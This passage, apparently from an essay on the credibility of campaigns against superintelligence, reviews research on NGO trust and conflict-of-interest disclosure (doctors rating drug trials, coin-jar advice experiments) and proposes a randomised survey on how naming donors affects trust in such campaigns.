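By this measure, the most convincing evidence is what campaigns have done under pressure, such as CeSIA's head signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Naming a large donor in audited accounts is also fairly hard to fake, because a campaign that made a false statement could lose its auditor, its charitable status or its reputation. A conflict-of-interest policy is the easiest to copy, though it may still help directors who want to behave well.

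### What research on trust has found

*The Credibility of Transnational NGOs* (2012), edited by the political scientists Gourevitch, Lake and Stein, collects studies of how groups earn trust when they monitor elections and working conditions, defend human rights, lend to the poor or deliver aid. The editors argue that good intentions aren't enough, because audiences can't observe them. People are more likely to believe a group if they think it shares their interests, if it has given something up for its position, if others can check its claims and if it would suffer for lying. Most of the evidence is from case studies, so it doesn't show how much any one of these conditions adds to trust.

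Election monitors can use all of these routes. Several teams may watch the same election, and a team that approves an obviously fraudulent vote will look foolish next to the others. A campaign against superintelligence can't prove its central warning this way, because the system it warns about doesn't exist yet. It has to rely more on the other routes, which may be why its funding gets so much attention.

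In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or no funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had (an odds ratio of 0.52). The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as poor ones. A campaign that discloses an unpopular donor should therefore expect people to trust even its careful work less.

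Readers with more information may react differently. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal covering 1,480 real manuscripts. Some reviewers saw the authors' declared conflicts and others did not, with no detectable difference in their ratings. The doctors in the earlier study had only a short summary to judge, while the reviewers had the whole manuscript. If that explains the difference, disclosure matters most to people who hear a campaign's message for a few seconds, as most of the public will.

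In *Who Cares About Crackdowns?*, Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2021) asked roughly 1,000 Americans to choose repeatedly between hypothetical versions of well-known charities that differed in features such as financial transparency and funding sources. People tended to prefer transparent organisations and those funded by many small donations. But they were choosing where to donate, and someone might give to a charity for reasons other than believing what it says.

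Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire. They asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. In half of the cases where advisers gained from high estimates, the researchers told the estimators about this incentive.

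| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but only by an extra $2.67, so their estimates ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that some may have felt a fair warning entitled them to push harder. A campaigner who has openly named a donor could be tempted in the same ways.

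The same team found similar effects in later experiments about house prices, published as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). But Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced the harm when the people receiving advice could punish their advisers at some cost to themselves. Campaigns face a similar threat. Unlike the advisers with the coin jars, they have reputations to lose, and journalists and lawmakers can stop listening to a group they catch exaggerating.

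Disclosure also works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a payment that would bias them. Advisers who would have to disclose the payment were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. This supports combining disclosure with refusing money, as FLI has done with donations. It also suggests that registers can help before anyone reads them, if a campaign turns down a gift it would be embarrassed to list.

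These experiments used coins, houses, drugs and charities, so their numbers may not apply to a call to ban superintelligence. A campaign could test this by showing the same text to four randomly assigned groups. It would tell one group that the money came from a cryptocurrency donor, another that it came from an investor in Anthropic, a third that it came from thousands of small donors, and the fourth nothing about the funding. Detecting a fall in trust from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 people in each group, which an organisation that spent $5.8 million on publicity in one year could afford. The survey should include separate questions about trust in the campaign and support for the ban, since people may distrust FLI and still want governments to stop superintelligence.
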